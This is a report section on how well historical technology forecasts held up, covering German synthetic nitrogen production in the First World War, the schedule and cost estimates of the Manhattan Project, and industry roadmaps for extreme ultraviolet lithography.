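| Oppau: about 92 tons of ammonia a day by the end of 1915 | Before the war | 80 tons a day in January 1916 |
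| New nitric acid plants, all firms: 4,300 tons of nitrogen a month | Autumn 1914 | Reached in December 1915 |
| High-pressure process: 56,000 tons of nitrogen a year | December 1914 to spring 1915 | 12,000 in 1915, 51,000 in 1916, 75,000 in 1917 |
| Cyanamide process: 86,000 tons of nitrogen a year | December 1914 to spring 1915 | 15,000 in 1915, then about 35,000 a year |
| New BASF plant at Leuna: 30,000 tons of nitrogen a year, later 130,000, then 200,000 | Spring 1916 to 1918 | 94,000 in 1918 from all BASF's plants |

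In 1914, a forecaster who considered only how well engineers understood each process would have wrongly picked cyanamide over the newer high-pressure process. German factories had been making cyanamide for several years, and the Ministry of Agriculture initially gave it priority. But it reached only about 40% of its target, while the high-pressure process passed its own target by 1917. Cyanamide needed more energy and labour, and from 1916 Germany was desperately short of both, so the government put its money into the high-pressure process. The cyanamide shortfall therefore partly reflects a change of plan.

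BASF had learned a lot by the time it built Leuna. According to Altrichter, it started production there only a year after breaking ground. The later targets were much less realistic. The government raised the first target more than fourfold under the Hindenburg programme, which aimed to double gunpowder output, and the new figure reflected what the army wanted rather than what BASF had shown it could build.

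### The American and British attempts

Germany's enemies found it hard to learn even what BASF had already achieved. *The Pressure of the Naval Blockade* (The Dominion, November 1915) reported that the German Chancellor had declared the country independent of foreign nitrates, and that British and French scientists were openly debating how much of this was true. The claim was false for German agriculture, but the nitric acid plants were only a month from reaching their target.

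The Allies were also under less pressure to copy the process because they could still buy nitrate from Chile. The United States' share of Chilean nitrate exports rose from 17% in 1913 to 47% in 1917, according to 1914-1918-online. Congress still provided for a domestic supply in the National Defense Act of 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson chose Sheffield, Alabama, as the site on 28 September 1917. The University of North Alabama's *Nitrate Plant* records that work on two plants began late that year and that both were nearly complete within a year. Business Alabama's *Historic Alabama* (2025) counts 1,700 temporary buildings and 236 permanent ones at the site.

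Nitrate Plant No. 1 was meant to use an American version of the Haber process that had been run only on a small scale. It never went into regular production. Plant No. 2 used the cyanamide process, which the American Cyanamid Company had been running commercially since before the war, and it worked when engineers tested it around the time of the armistice in November 1918. Neither plant supplied the war effort. The dam that was supposed to power the site did not generate electricity until 1925.

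The British government chose Billingham, in north-east England, for an ammonia plant late in the war but had not built it by the armistice. The chemical firm Brunner Mond later took over the site and produced its first ammonia there at the end of 1924, more than eleven years after Oppau. Both governments wanted nitrate for the war, so in effect they missed their deadline when the fighting ended.

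Britain and the United States no longer needed to hurry after the war, which partly explains their slow progress. Their governments had little reason to pay for more nitrate than farmers would buy, and Chile could still supply it. Billingham's six years of delay after the armistice therefore don't reflect technical difficulty alone. The American case is also less damning than it looks, because Plant No. 1 had about a year before the armistice, whereas BASF had needed four years to get from Haber's apparatus to Oppau.

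But inexperience was probably a large part of the problem too. The two Alabama plants had the same customer and were built at the same time, and the one that worked used a process its builders already knew. Travis (2015) writes in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* that firms struggled until the mid-1920s to develop rivals to the Haber-Bosch process, mostly based on research begun between 1916 and 1918. These firms therefore took at least about six years, longer than BASF had, even though they knew from the start that the process could work on a large scale.

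BASF's patents on the catalyst and the lined vessel dated from 1910 and 1911, so much of what its rivals lacked was practical knowledge rather than the central ideas. Bosch described how his firm had to design its own valves, compressors and measuring instruments because nobody sold suitable ones, and most of these had to work at the same time for the plant to run at all. A competitor could read about the steel lining in the patent, but it would still have to work out for itself how to keep its compressors running.

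Firms could also make synthetic ammonia without BASF's help. The Italian chemist Luigi Casale developed his own process, and the American firm Du Pont used it to become one of the two main US producers by 1929. The Soviet atomic bomb is another case of copying, in which the government stayed committed throughout.

### Who was in a position to forecast well

The best forecasts in this history came from people who already had a plant running and were planning the next one or two years. BASF's pre-war plan for Oppau and the nitric acid target of 1914 were both of this kind, and turned out reasonably well. The firm's record before Oppau opened is much weaker. It knew the laboratory process better than anyone else, but this was not enough to predict when the first factory would open. It had spent years on processes it later abandoned, and its engineers did not foresee that hydrogen would damage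 steel.

In 1914 several German manufacturers that ran plants exaggerated what they could produce in order to win government contracts, and officials without plants of their own had little means of telling which to believe. Emil Fischer, the chemist who reviewed the options for the War Ministry's raw materials office, recommended BASF's process on 1 October 1914, when it had been running for about a year. The output figures for 1917 and 1918 support his recommendation, but the Ministry of Agriculture, which had much of the same evidence in autumn 1914, preferred cyanamide.

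## Building a schedule from the tasks that remain: enriched uranium and the atomic bomb

Unlike BASF after Oppau opened, the planners of the first atomic bombs had no working plant to learn from. They had to list everything they still needed to build, estimate how long each part would take, and give their governments a date. British and American officials did this repeatedly between 1941 and 1945, and enough of their estimates survive to compare with what happened.

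### How an engineering schedule works

In late 1942 a committee of industrial engineers reviewing the American project worked backwards from the output it wanted. It first set how much bomb material the factories would have to produce each month. It then worked out which plants could supply that amount, estimated what each would cost to build, and recommended hiring experienced firms to build and run them.

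The planners get a date by estimating how long each task will take and deciding which tasks can be done at the same time. Ord charts the bomb's prerequisites, showing which parts are all necessary and which are alternatives to each other. A project has to wait for the last of its necessary parts to be finished, but only for the first of any set of alternatives.

Suppose a bomb needs both a design and a supply of material, and three rival plants could produce the material in 24, 30 and 36 months. The material is ready after 24 months, so a design that takes 20 months adds no delay, but one that takes 28 months delays the bomb by four months. The total cost includes the design and all three plants, even the two that finish later.

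In 1941, British planners built their schedule for the bomb from the tasks that remained. One of their experts thought part of the bomb's mechanism would take one or two months to work out. Since this could be done while a factory made the enriched uranium, they allowed no extra time for it. By April 1945, the American laboratory designing the bombs employed about 6,100 people and was still struggling with one of its two designs.

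That shows the method's main weakness. A schedule contains only the tasks its makers know about. Any task they overlook counts as zero months, which always makes the forecast too early.

### The forecasts of 1939 to 1942

In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that nobody could make a bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". He was judging the scale of the work and gave no date. His judgement was reasonable given the laboratory equipment of the time. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short history, notes that in 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

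The first American date came from a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton. The committee reported on 17 May 1941 that a bomb might be ready at some unknown date, but certainly not before 1945. This disappointed Vannevar Bush, who was organising American science for the war. The forecast proved correct, but the committee deserves only limited credit because it did not yet understand what a workable bomb would require.

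The British were much more optimistic. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists advising the British government, reported in July that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The estimate came from the chemical firm ICI, which had consulted an engineer at the manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers. The committee expected a plant costing about £5 million, or $20 million, to supply three bombs a month. It assumed that no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character" would arise and warned that any considerable delay in starting would push the date back by the same amount.

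Compton's committee reconsidered after the British report reached Washington. On 6 November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told President Roosevelt that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years, "if all possible effort" went into the programme. It expected the separation plant to cost between $50 million and $100 million and everything else about $30 million, and called these "only the roughest estimates".

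Over the next six months the Americans grew more hopeful. At a meeting in January 1942 the scientists tried to predict when each production method would give results. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, released in August 1945, calls these dates "no more than guesses". In March Bush sent Roosevelt a progress report that gave 1944 as a possible completion date. In his covering note, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), he was more cautious and called the way to full accomplishment "still exceedingly difficult".

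The most optimistic American forecast followed in May. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy in the bomb work, met the heads of the rival research programmes on 23 May. Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb* that they informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by the start of that year. A few days earlier, Conant had estimated that taking all the methods to the production stage would commit the government to $500 million.

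Bush and Conant's report of 13 June 1942 drew on that meeting. In Smyth's paraphrase, the report judged that full-scale plants could probably start "soon enough to be of military significance" if they had adequate funds and priorities, but it gave no start date. Roosevelt approved the report four days later, asking only whether Bush had the money.

### The report of 15 December 1942

By December the project had a military commander, General Leslie Groves, and was about to start building factories. Bush chaired the committee that oversaw it and signed its report to the government. The Military Policy Committee (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, wrote that it could not predict when production would reach one bomb a month. Instead, it graded the chances that production at this rate would begin by three dates:

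- before 1 June 1944: a chance, but "an extremely small one"
- before 1 January 1945: "a somewhat better chance"
- before or during the first half of 1945: "a good chance".

All three estimates depended on immediate construction with the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff. Without those conditions, the committee thought it "absolutely impossible" to give a date and warned that the accumulated delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime measure. Its single best estimate, given in the summary at the front, was about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945.

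This forecast is better than any of the earlier ones in that it specifies the event, the condition, and a range. But it is incomplete, because the committee did not say how likely a date after mid-1945 or outright failure was. The physicists it consulted put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, so a small doubt remained about the principle itself.

The forecast's condition was largely met, so it is fair to compare the forecast with the outcome. Groves had already obtained a high priority rating in September 1942, and Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

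The Americans tested a plutonium device on 16 July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in August. Production of completed bombs at one a month began in July, about two weeks after the period in which the committee saw a good chance of it. The factories may have begun producing enough material for one bomb a month a little earlier, since the first plutonium was reaching the bomb laboratory by February. The committee's wording could mean either. Its single best estimate was about half a year too early.

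By the spring of 1945 the schedule was much more precise. *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), a memorandum to the Secretary of War dated 23 April, said that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August. Groves had earlier hoped to have a plutonium bomb in late spring, but he had given that up because his staff had not solved some scientific difficulties. He now expected to have enough material to test one in early July, and to be able to drop one every ten days from the latter part of August.

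| Forecast made | By | Date forecast | Cost forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Niels Bohr | Never, unless the US became "one huge factory" | None | The project took about 0.4% of US output at its peak |
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Not before 1945 | None | Correct |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for one bomb by end of 1943 | $20 million for a plant | About 19 months late; plants cost over 40 times as much |
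| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Three to four years, so late 1944 to late 1945 | $50–100 million for a plant | Within the range; plants cost at least 9 to 17 times as much |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush | 1944 | None | At least 6 months late |
| May 1942 | Conant and the programme heads | Six bombs by July 1944, perhaps by January | $500 million for all methods | Over a year late; about 4 times the cost |
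| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Soon enough to matter in the war | None in Smyth's paraphrase | Correct, but vague |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Production from about the start of 1945; "good chance" by mid-1945 | $400 million in total | About 6 months after the best estimate; about 5 times the cost |
| April 1945 | Groves | First uranium bomb about 1 August 1945 | None | Dropped on 6 August |

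Between May and December 1942, the expected completion date moved back by about six months, almost as fast as time passed. Over the 28 months between December 1942 and April 1945, it moved back by another seven months. These figures are rough because the May forecast was for six bombs, while the later ones were for a first bomb or the start of production.

The forecasts also became more accurate relative to their horizons. The MAUD Committee's error was almost two-thirds of its horizon. The best estimate from December 1942 was wrong by about a quarter of its horizon, and Groves's by about 5%. We would expect the error in years to shrink as the date approached, but the fall in the relative error suggests that the planners were also learning.

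The MAUD Committee's schedule depended on an immediate start, which nobody made. Britain never built the plant, and Ord dates America's major commitment to September 1942, fourteen months after the British report. The committee had allowed about two and a half years. Counted from September 1942, that runs to early 1945, only four or five months before the material for the uranium bomb was ready. But counting from the later date makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because scientists had used those fourteen months to do much of the research the committee had expected to fit into its schedule.

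### What the project cost

In a December 1942 report, the Military Policy Committee put the cost of the programme at "of the order of $400 million", but said that too much was unknown to estimate it even approximately. Gosling cites the report's figure as half a billion dollars, but the report gives $400 million. The final cost was about $2 billion, roughly five times the estimate. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945, including $76 million for aircraft and their crews, while Gosling puts spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The project spent more than twice the original estimate in 1944 alone.

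The overrun differed greatly from plant to plant. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put the cost of the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, at about $390 million through 1945. The other two figures in the last column below follow from that one and Ord's breakdown of the total. They include operating costs, which the 1942 estimates left out, so they overstate the error somewhat.

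| Plant | Construction estimate, December 1942 | Approximate cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25, Oak Ridge) | $150 million | $510 million |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $390 million |
| Electromagnetic (Y-12, Oak Ridge) | $10 million | $470 million |

The electromagnetic plant had by far the largest overrun. In 1942 the planners intended to build only a small one, though they already expected to enlarge it during construction. Heavy water, which they wanted mainly as a fallback, cost about what they had planned. They allowed $20 million for making it, and Ord's figure of 1% of total spending comes to roughly that amount.

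The older estimates were much worse. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, over 40 times what the British had expected to pay for one. In summer 1945 these plants could supply one bomb every two months, while the MAUD Committee had promised three a month. Part of the gap arose because the American bomb used several times as much material as the British had assumed.

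Early in his paper, Ord puts the project's peak spending at about a two-thousandth (0.05%) of American gross domestic product (GDP), but later he puts it at 0.4%. He also reports that the whole programme cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP and that 51% of the money was spent in 1944, so spending that year was about 0.38% of GDP. The later figure is therefore right, and the earlier one is too low by a factor of about eight.

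At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about one in every 500 American workers. Working conditions were bad and people kept leaving, so the total number who worked on it at some point was far higher, around 500,000. Popp and colleagues write that the contractor at Hanford hired over 94,000 people to maintain an average workforce of 22,500. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States.

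Bohr had said that making a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory, and when he saw the scale of the project, he joked that he had been right. Taken literally, his claim overstated the effort by a factor of more than a hundred. The project was enormous for a single industrial undertaking, but it cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

### Why the dates held better than the costs

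The managers accepted higher costs to finish sooner. Their most expensive decision was to build several kinds of plant at once. In May 1942 Conant could not tell which method would work fastest, and he feared that dropping any of them might cause a serious delay. The hope in the June report was that the project could narrow four methods to one, or at most two, within six months. By December the committee had dropped only one, the centrifuge.

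If three methods each have a 50% chance of being ready by a given date, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The builder pays for three plants instead of one to get that increase. In practice the methods were not fully independent, because they needed the same scarce workers and materials, so the gain was probably smaller.

Backing more than one enrichment method was worthwhile because the experts could not rank the methods reliably. The engineers who reviewed the project in late 1942 thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. They did not consider the electromagnetic method, at its existing capacity, a practical solution to the military problem. Conant disagreed and argued for a larger electromagnetic plant. The diffusion plant then ran into manufacturing trouble and took in its first process gas only in January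 1945. In April, Groves reported that only the electromagnetic plant had so far brought uranium to the required purity. If the government had backed only gaseous diffusion, the uranium bomb would almost certainly not have been ready before the war ended.

Groves recalled that in 1942 the planners expected at least one method to meet insurmountable difficulties, but none did. In the summer of 1944 he added a small thermal diffusion plant, and by the following spring his engineers were running the different uranium plants as stages of a single process. The methods had begun as alternatives, and nobody had included combining them in the schedule.

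The managers also accepted higher costs to remove steps from the schedule. Industrial firms normally build a pilot plant, a small version of a factory, to find faults before they commit to the full size. Groves's project went almost straight to full scale. Gosling writes that this violated "all manufacturing practices" and led to repeated shutdowns and endless troubleshooting when the plants started up. The engineers had to settle on designs before the research was finished, knowing that later results would force changes. Secrecy helped because Groves did not have to defend each overrun in public and could count on money as long as the White House supported him.

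Some of the extra cost came from underestimating how much material each bomb would need. Scientists raised their estimate between June and December 1942. The committee could have accepted a later date, but it kept the goal of one bomb a month and asked for more money to build larger plants.

The December forecast requested priority and $315 million in further funds, and gave its predicted date as the reason to grant them. Once Roosevelt approved it, the forecast was also a plan, and Groves ran the project to meet that date. Unlike forecasters such as Crookes or Buckingham, engineers who schedule their own project can therefore influence whether the forecast comes true.

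Planners who are also asking for money have an incentive to be optimistic, and Conant worried about this. In late 1942 he reminded Compton of his duty to make honest estimates, saying he would hate the record to show that American scientists had "lost their critical acumen" in the excitement. The chemical firm DuPont, which was reluctant to take on the plutonium work despite pressure from Groves, was more pessimistic. It thought that mass production of plutonium was possible by 1945 under the best of circumstances, but unlikely. DuPont got the date right but underestimated the chances of success, though it contributed to that success by building the plant itself.

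### Was the timetabling very accurate?

The uranium and plutonium bombs needed different materials and designs, yet the Americans dropped them only three days apart. That gap is less than 1% of the three years since Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. Ord says the close timing may partly be a coincidence, but he also credits "very accurate timetabling and prediction".

The three-day gap is weak evidence for this because it measures when the air force used the bombs. The Americans had already exploded a plutonium device on 16 July, three weeks before they dropped the uranium bomb. That gap is still small, about 2% of the three years, but the planners had not forecast it either. They had once hoped for a plutonium bomb in late spring, months before the uranium one, but by April 1945 Groves expected it to be usable about three weeks after the uranium bomb. The two branches finished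 close together because the plutonium bomb first fell behind schedule and then recovered faster than Groves expected.

Ord himself raises a more basic objection, that the managers adjusted their effort to meet the date. If a project has a fixed deadline and an almost open budget, errors in the original plan lead mainly to extra spending. A fivefold overrun suggests many such errors. We cannot know how late the bomb would have been with a budget of $400 million, but it would not have been ready in August 1945.

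Ord would presumably reply that this kind of adjustment also requires good forecasting. To get a late branch back on schedule, a manager has to notice early that it is late and judge how much extra effort it needs. Money also could not fix every delay. In April 1945 an unsolved scientific problem was holding up the plutonium bomb, and more construction workers would not have helped.

Both points seem right, but they support a narrower claim than the one he makes. The project's managers were very good at controlling a schedule over the next few months but only fair at predicting one two or three years ahead. The estimate made in December 1942 was probably their best long-range forecast, and even with top priority and five times the money, the bomb came about six months after the date they thought most likely. The informal forecast that many of the same people made in May 1942 was off by more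 than a year.

It is also unclear whether the target date they met was the one that mattered most to them. They had started because they feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, before they had a bomb of their own.

### The German decision and forecasts that fulfil themselves

German officials faced the same choice at almost the same time and made the opposite decision. In December 1941, as the war in Russia turned against Germany, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used. The army then handed its uranium project back to a civilian research council. A review in February 1942 described a uranium or plutonium explosive as possible future work whose prospects could not yet be reliably assessed. In June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved the expansion of the American programme, the armaments minister Albert Speer became convinced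 that trying to develop a bomb was futile.

According to Popp and colleagues, Speer began the V-2 rocket programme only after reaching this conclusion. The rocket cost about 2 billion marks, which they judge burdened Germany's economy about as much as $2 billion burdened America's. The wartime uranium project received an estimated 10 million marks. Germany could therefore pay for one project on this scale, and it chose the rocket.

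Germany produced no equivalent of the December 1942 report, with its list of plants and graded dates. Popp and colleagues argue that the German bomb programme never started. No German scientist had produced a sound account of how a bomb would work, like the one Frisch and Peierls gave the British in 1940, so officials had no basis for a schedule. The historian Mark Walker disagrees, and thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials and resources available. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

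Judging by the American record, Speer was probably right. The United States needed about three years from mid-1942, even with a larger economy and no bombing of its factories, and Germany had less than three years left in the war. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940. By their estimate, the decision of June 1942 came two years too late to affect whether Germany could build a bomb.

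But the outcome cannot confirm his judgement, because officials who believed that a bomb would come too late did not fund the plants needed to build one. The American forecast also helped bring about its own result. Roosevelt funded the work because his advisers told him that a bomb could be ready in time, and it was ready largely because he funded it.

The Military Policy Committee warned that a lower priority could delay the project so much that it would not be worth continuing. If Roosevelt had refused to give it the highest priority, the committee might have recommended stopping, and later readers could have taken the absence of a bomb as proof that the sceptics were right.

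Such a forecast can still be wrong. Despite government backing, the atomic bomb project did not produce six bombs by July 1944, and German cyanamide production did not reach its target in 1915. Backing raises the chance of success, but the forecaster has to judge by how much.

British and American planners considered more than the date when deciding whether to proceed. The MAUD Committee argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon. The American planners similarly argued for continuing with plutonium because they expected atomic power to be important after the war. At least part of their project could therefore have survived an unfavorable forecast. The German order of December 1941 allowed no such exception, so a German scientist who honestly forecast that a bomb would take four years would have been recommending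 that the work stop.

A mistaken forecast about Germany also helped keep the American project on schedule. Conant reasoned in 1942 that if several methods looked workable to American scientists, the Germans would probably find one too, and he thought they might be as much as a year ahead. That December the Military Policy Committee repeated that Germany could have a lead of six months or a year, while admitting that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Rudolf Peierls, who worked on the British programme, had searched German scientific journals early in the war and found no sign of a crash programme. His evidence was better than Conant's, but an intelligence officer could not rule out deception. Fear of a German lead remained one of the main reasons for pursuing every method at once.

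## Industry roadmaps: extreme ultraviolet lithography

No one in the chip industry has the authority General Groves had to order everyone on the bomb project to work towards one date. Rival manufacturers buy machines, chemicals and materials from many separate suppliers. From 1992 American chipmakers tried to coordinate these companies with a shared roadmap, which an international version, the ITRS, replaced at the end of the 1990s. Most of the dates for EUV lithography in these roadmaps, and in the company plans built around them, were four to fourteen years too early.

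### Dates worked back from the chips wanted

The planners started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) used roughly this procedure:

1. Extend past trends in memory size and processor performance for 15 years, to find how small a chip's features should be in each year.
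2. Work out what each part of manufacturing, including lithography, must achieve to make features that small.
3. Judge whether research at its present level will get there in time, and list the gaps.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap gave a date of 2006 for features of 100 nanometres (nm). The association based such targets on "economic and competitive necessity", and warned readers not to take the technologies it listed as the most likely solutions. It admitted that many areas had no known solution for 100 nm and below. A roadmap date is therefore the year the industry needs a technology, which may be earlier than anyone can supply it.

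Suppliers had good reason to treat the dates as forecasts anyway. *Patterning roadmap* (2017) reports that the industry drew up the original roadmap to help chipmakers and suppliers plan their research. A firm that waited until a machine was certain to be needed would have started years too late. In ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001), each date is the year in which a factory first ships chips in volume, and the machines, masks and chemicals have to be on sale a year earlier. JEITA's *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成18年度報告* (2006), a Japanese industry committee's annual report, says that the first test machines ("alpha tools") should be ready three years before a chip is due and improved "beta tools" two years before, so a chip due in 2007 needed an alpha tool in 2004.

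The roadmaps did contain some information about feasibility. The planners coloured each requirement white if a manufacturable solution existed, yellow if they knew of one, and red if they didn't. Semiconductor Digest noted that in the 1999 edition the red boxes had come to look like a brick wall across the path to 70 nm chips in 2008. Anyone who wanted to know what would probably happen, rather than what the industry wanted, should have paid at least as much attention to the colours as to the target dates.

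The roadmap's target dates could also be too late. Levinson (2003), a lithographer at the chipmaker AMD, showed that between the 1994 and 2001 editions the industry had brought forward its targets for the transistor gate, one of the smallest features on a chip, by nine years. Chipmakers were shrinking features faster than the roadmap required, while the extreme ultraviolet machine that was supposed to make this possible fell further behind schedule.

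### A machine whose parts had to be ready together

Lithography projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography chapter of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition* (2005) gives the formula for the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the half pitch (half the distance from one line to the next), λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. EUV lithography reduces λ to 13.5 nm.

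In an EUV machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, and the hot plasma emits the light. VerWey (2024) gives this description in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, the fullest history of the technology used in this report. Mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer, and the whole process takes place in a vacuum. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light, according to *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* (Shilov, 2016), so only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, is left after eight reflections. The mask is also a mirror. *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (Halfhill, 2003) describes a blank mask as a stack of about 80 layers, all of which have to be flat and free of defects.

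A fault in any one of these parts made the others useless. A bright source with defective masks would print faulty chips, and perfect masks with a dim source would print good chips too slowly to pay for the machine. ITRS published a formula for the cost of each exposure, which in simplified form is

cost per exposure = (yearly cost of machine, labour, space and materials) ÷ (good exposures per year) + (cost of mask) ÷ (exposures per mask)

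The slower an EUV machine runs, the more its purchase price adds to the cost of each exposure. ASML's pre-production machine cost about $120 million in 2010, or $24 million a year if the owner spreads the price over five years. The one at Imec, a Belgian research centre, ran at about a tenth of its target of 60 wafers an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Light Makers Playing Catchup*. As a rough estimate, if such a machine works 70% of the time, its price alone adds about $650 to every exposure at six wafers an hour and $65 at 60.

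After the 2003 edition, the roadmap's lithographers decided to list a method as a near-term solution only if its masks and resists would also be ready on time, Semiconductor Digest reports. EUV was still far from meeting that requirement. Kemp and Wurm (2006) wrote in *EUV lithography* that toolmakers were already delivering alpha tools, but that the source, masks, optics and resist all needed significant further work.

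### The forecasts and what happened

VerWey writes that by the mid-1990s the roadmap called for a new kind of lithography to be ready for high-volume manufacturing by 2005. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid three US national laboratories $250 million to develop EUV. The consortium aimed to have a machine "on the floor in 2004".

Intel then made the most specific public forecast. Halfhill reported that in February 2003 the company planned pilot production in 2007–2008 and mass production in 2009. IBM, its main rival in manufacturing technology, refused to name a date. It gave three reasons, all of which turned out to be good ones: it didn't know when the machines would be widely available, when anyone could make enough defect-free mask blanks, or how long DUV would last.

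| Forecast made | By | Event and date forecast | Outcome | Error | Error ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | US roadmap | New lithography in volume production, 2005 | 2019 | +14 years | About +140% |
| About 1997 | EUV LLC | Machine "on the floor", 2004 | 2013 (production system) | +9 years | About +130% |
| February 2003 | Intel | Mass production at Intel, 2009 | 2023 | +14 years | About +230% |
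| About 2006 | ASML, Nikon and Canon | Production machines, 2009 | 2013 (ASML only) | +4 years | About +130% |
| 2006 | Industry forecast | EUV in production, 2013 | 2019 | +6 years | About +85% |
| 2017 | Chipmakers | Production within two years | 2019 (Samsung and TSMC) | About 0 | About 0% |

The size of several of these errors depends on what counts as the event. VerWey describes the EUV LLC's target once as a factory-ready machine and once as an alpha tool. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, so if the consortium meant an alpha tool, it was off by only two years. Intel's forecast looks better if we score it against the first chips from any company, which came in 2019, but it still missed by ten years on a six-year horizon.

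The toolmakers' row makes ASML's record look better than it was. VerWey calls the machines ASML shipped in 2013 "allegedly" production-ready, and chipmakers did not sell products made with them until six years later. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, so neither delivered the production machines it had promised.

The expected date for EUV slipped repeatedly. Writing on SemiWiki in about 2014, Paul McLellan recounted a conference speech that traced the industry's predictions. In 2003 the industry expected EUV in 2009, in 2005 it expected 2011, and in 2006 it expected 2013, so the date slipped four years in three. By the time of McLellan's article it had moved to 2015, a slip of only two years in about eight, but it then slipped another four. Hans Meiling, who ran ASML's EUV marketing, later said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that "every year it was always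 one more year".

The 2017 forecast was much better, though still wrong about some of the companies. Machines were already in factories when Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) reported that Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and IBM all planned to use EUV within two years. Samsung and TSMC did, so the forecast was right about the technology, but GlobalFoundries abandoned the chip generation concerned in 2018, and Intel did not use EUV in production until 2023.

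IRDS (2020), the successor to the ITRS, said that EUV, on roadmaps since 2001, was "finally" in volume production. But the American roadmap had already shown EUV as a research path in 1997.

### What EUV cost

The price forecasts were no better than the date forecasts. In 2001 EUV's backers expected a machine to cost between $15 million and $20 million, and publicly disputed an estimate of $40 million. The pre-production machine of 2010 cost about $120 million, which was six to eight times their forecast and three times the estimate they had disputed.

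By 2012 ASML was short of money, so it turned to its customers. According to VerWey, Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, for research and shares in the company. The $6 billion total was 24 times what EUV LLC had promised the national laboratories in 1997, though some of it bought equity that the chipmakers could later sell. ASML also agreed that year to buy Cymer, the Californian firm developing the light source, for $2.5 billion.

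The Manhattan Project's managers overspent too, but they were only about six months late, while EUV's backers were many years late, partly because the money for EUV arrived late. World chip sales fell by 32% in 2001 and recovered slowly, which cut research budgets while the industry still hoped for machines by 2005. Only Intel could easily afford to keep paying. No firm was willing to build three kinds of EUV machine at full scale to see which worked first.

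### Watts promised and watts delivered

Van Gerven writes in *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (2025) that the weak light source was by far the main reason EUV missed its planned introduction around 2010. Engineers measure the source's power where the light enters the rest of the machine. Chipmakers long believed they needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, according to the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. By comparison, the DUV machines of 2016 processed 175 to 275 wafers an hour, according to Shilov.

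| Year | Promised or hoped for | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Nearly 100 W by about the end of the year | 11 W, after an upgrade then under way |
| About 2012 | – | 50 W for 40% of the time |
| 2013 | 250 W (an earlier target for this year) | 55 W |
| Early 2016 | 250 W in 2016 or 2017 | 80 W at chipmakers; 200 W for one hour at ASML |
| 2017 | – | 250 W |
| 2024 | Over 500 W in ASML's next machine | – |
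| 2025 | 600 W during the year | – |

ASML and both of its source suppliers made the 2011 promise, IEEE Spectrum reports. The figure for about 2012 overstates the light source's useful power. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Remains Elusive* estimated that 50 watts for 40% of the time was equivalent to 25 watts in a working machine, which needs light for at least 80% of the time. The 2013 figures are from IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography Is Brightening Up*. By then the source had reached less than a quarter of the power ASML had once expected by that year. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) still called tens of watts a major milestone.

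By 2016 ASML had run a 200-watt source for an hour, and its strategic marketing director, Michael Lercel, told IEEE Spectrum that reaching 250 watts was not a big step. This time the forecast was right. ASML was by then improving something that already worked, as BASF was after Oppau opened, whereas in 2011 ASML had promised a ninefold increase within about six months.

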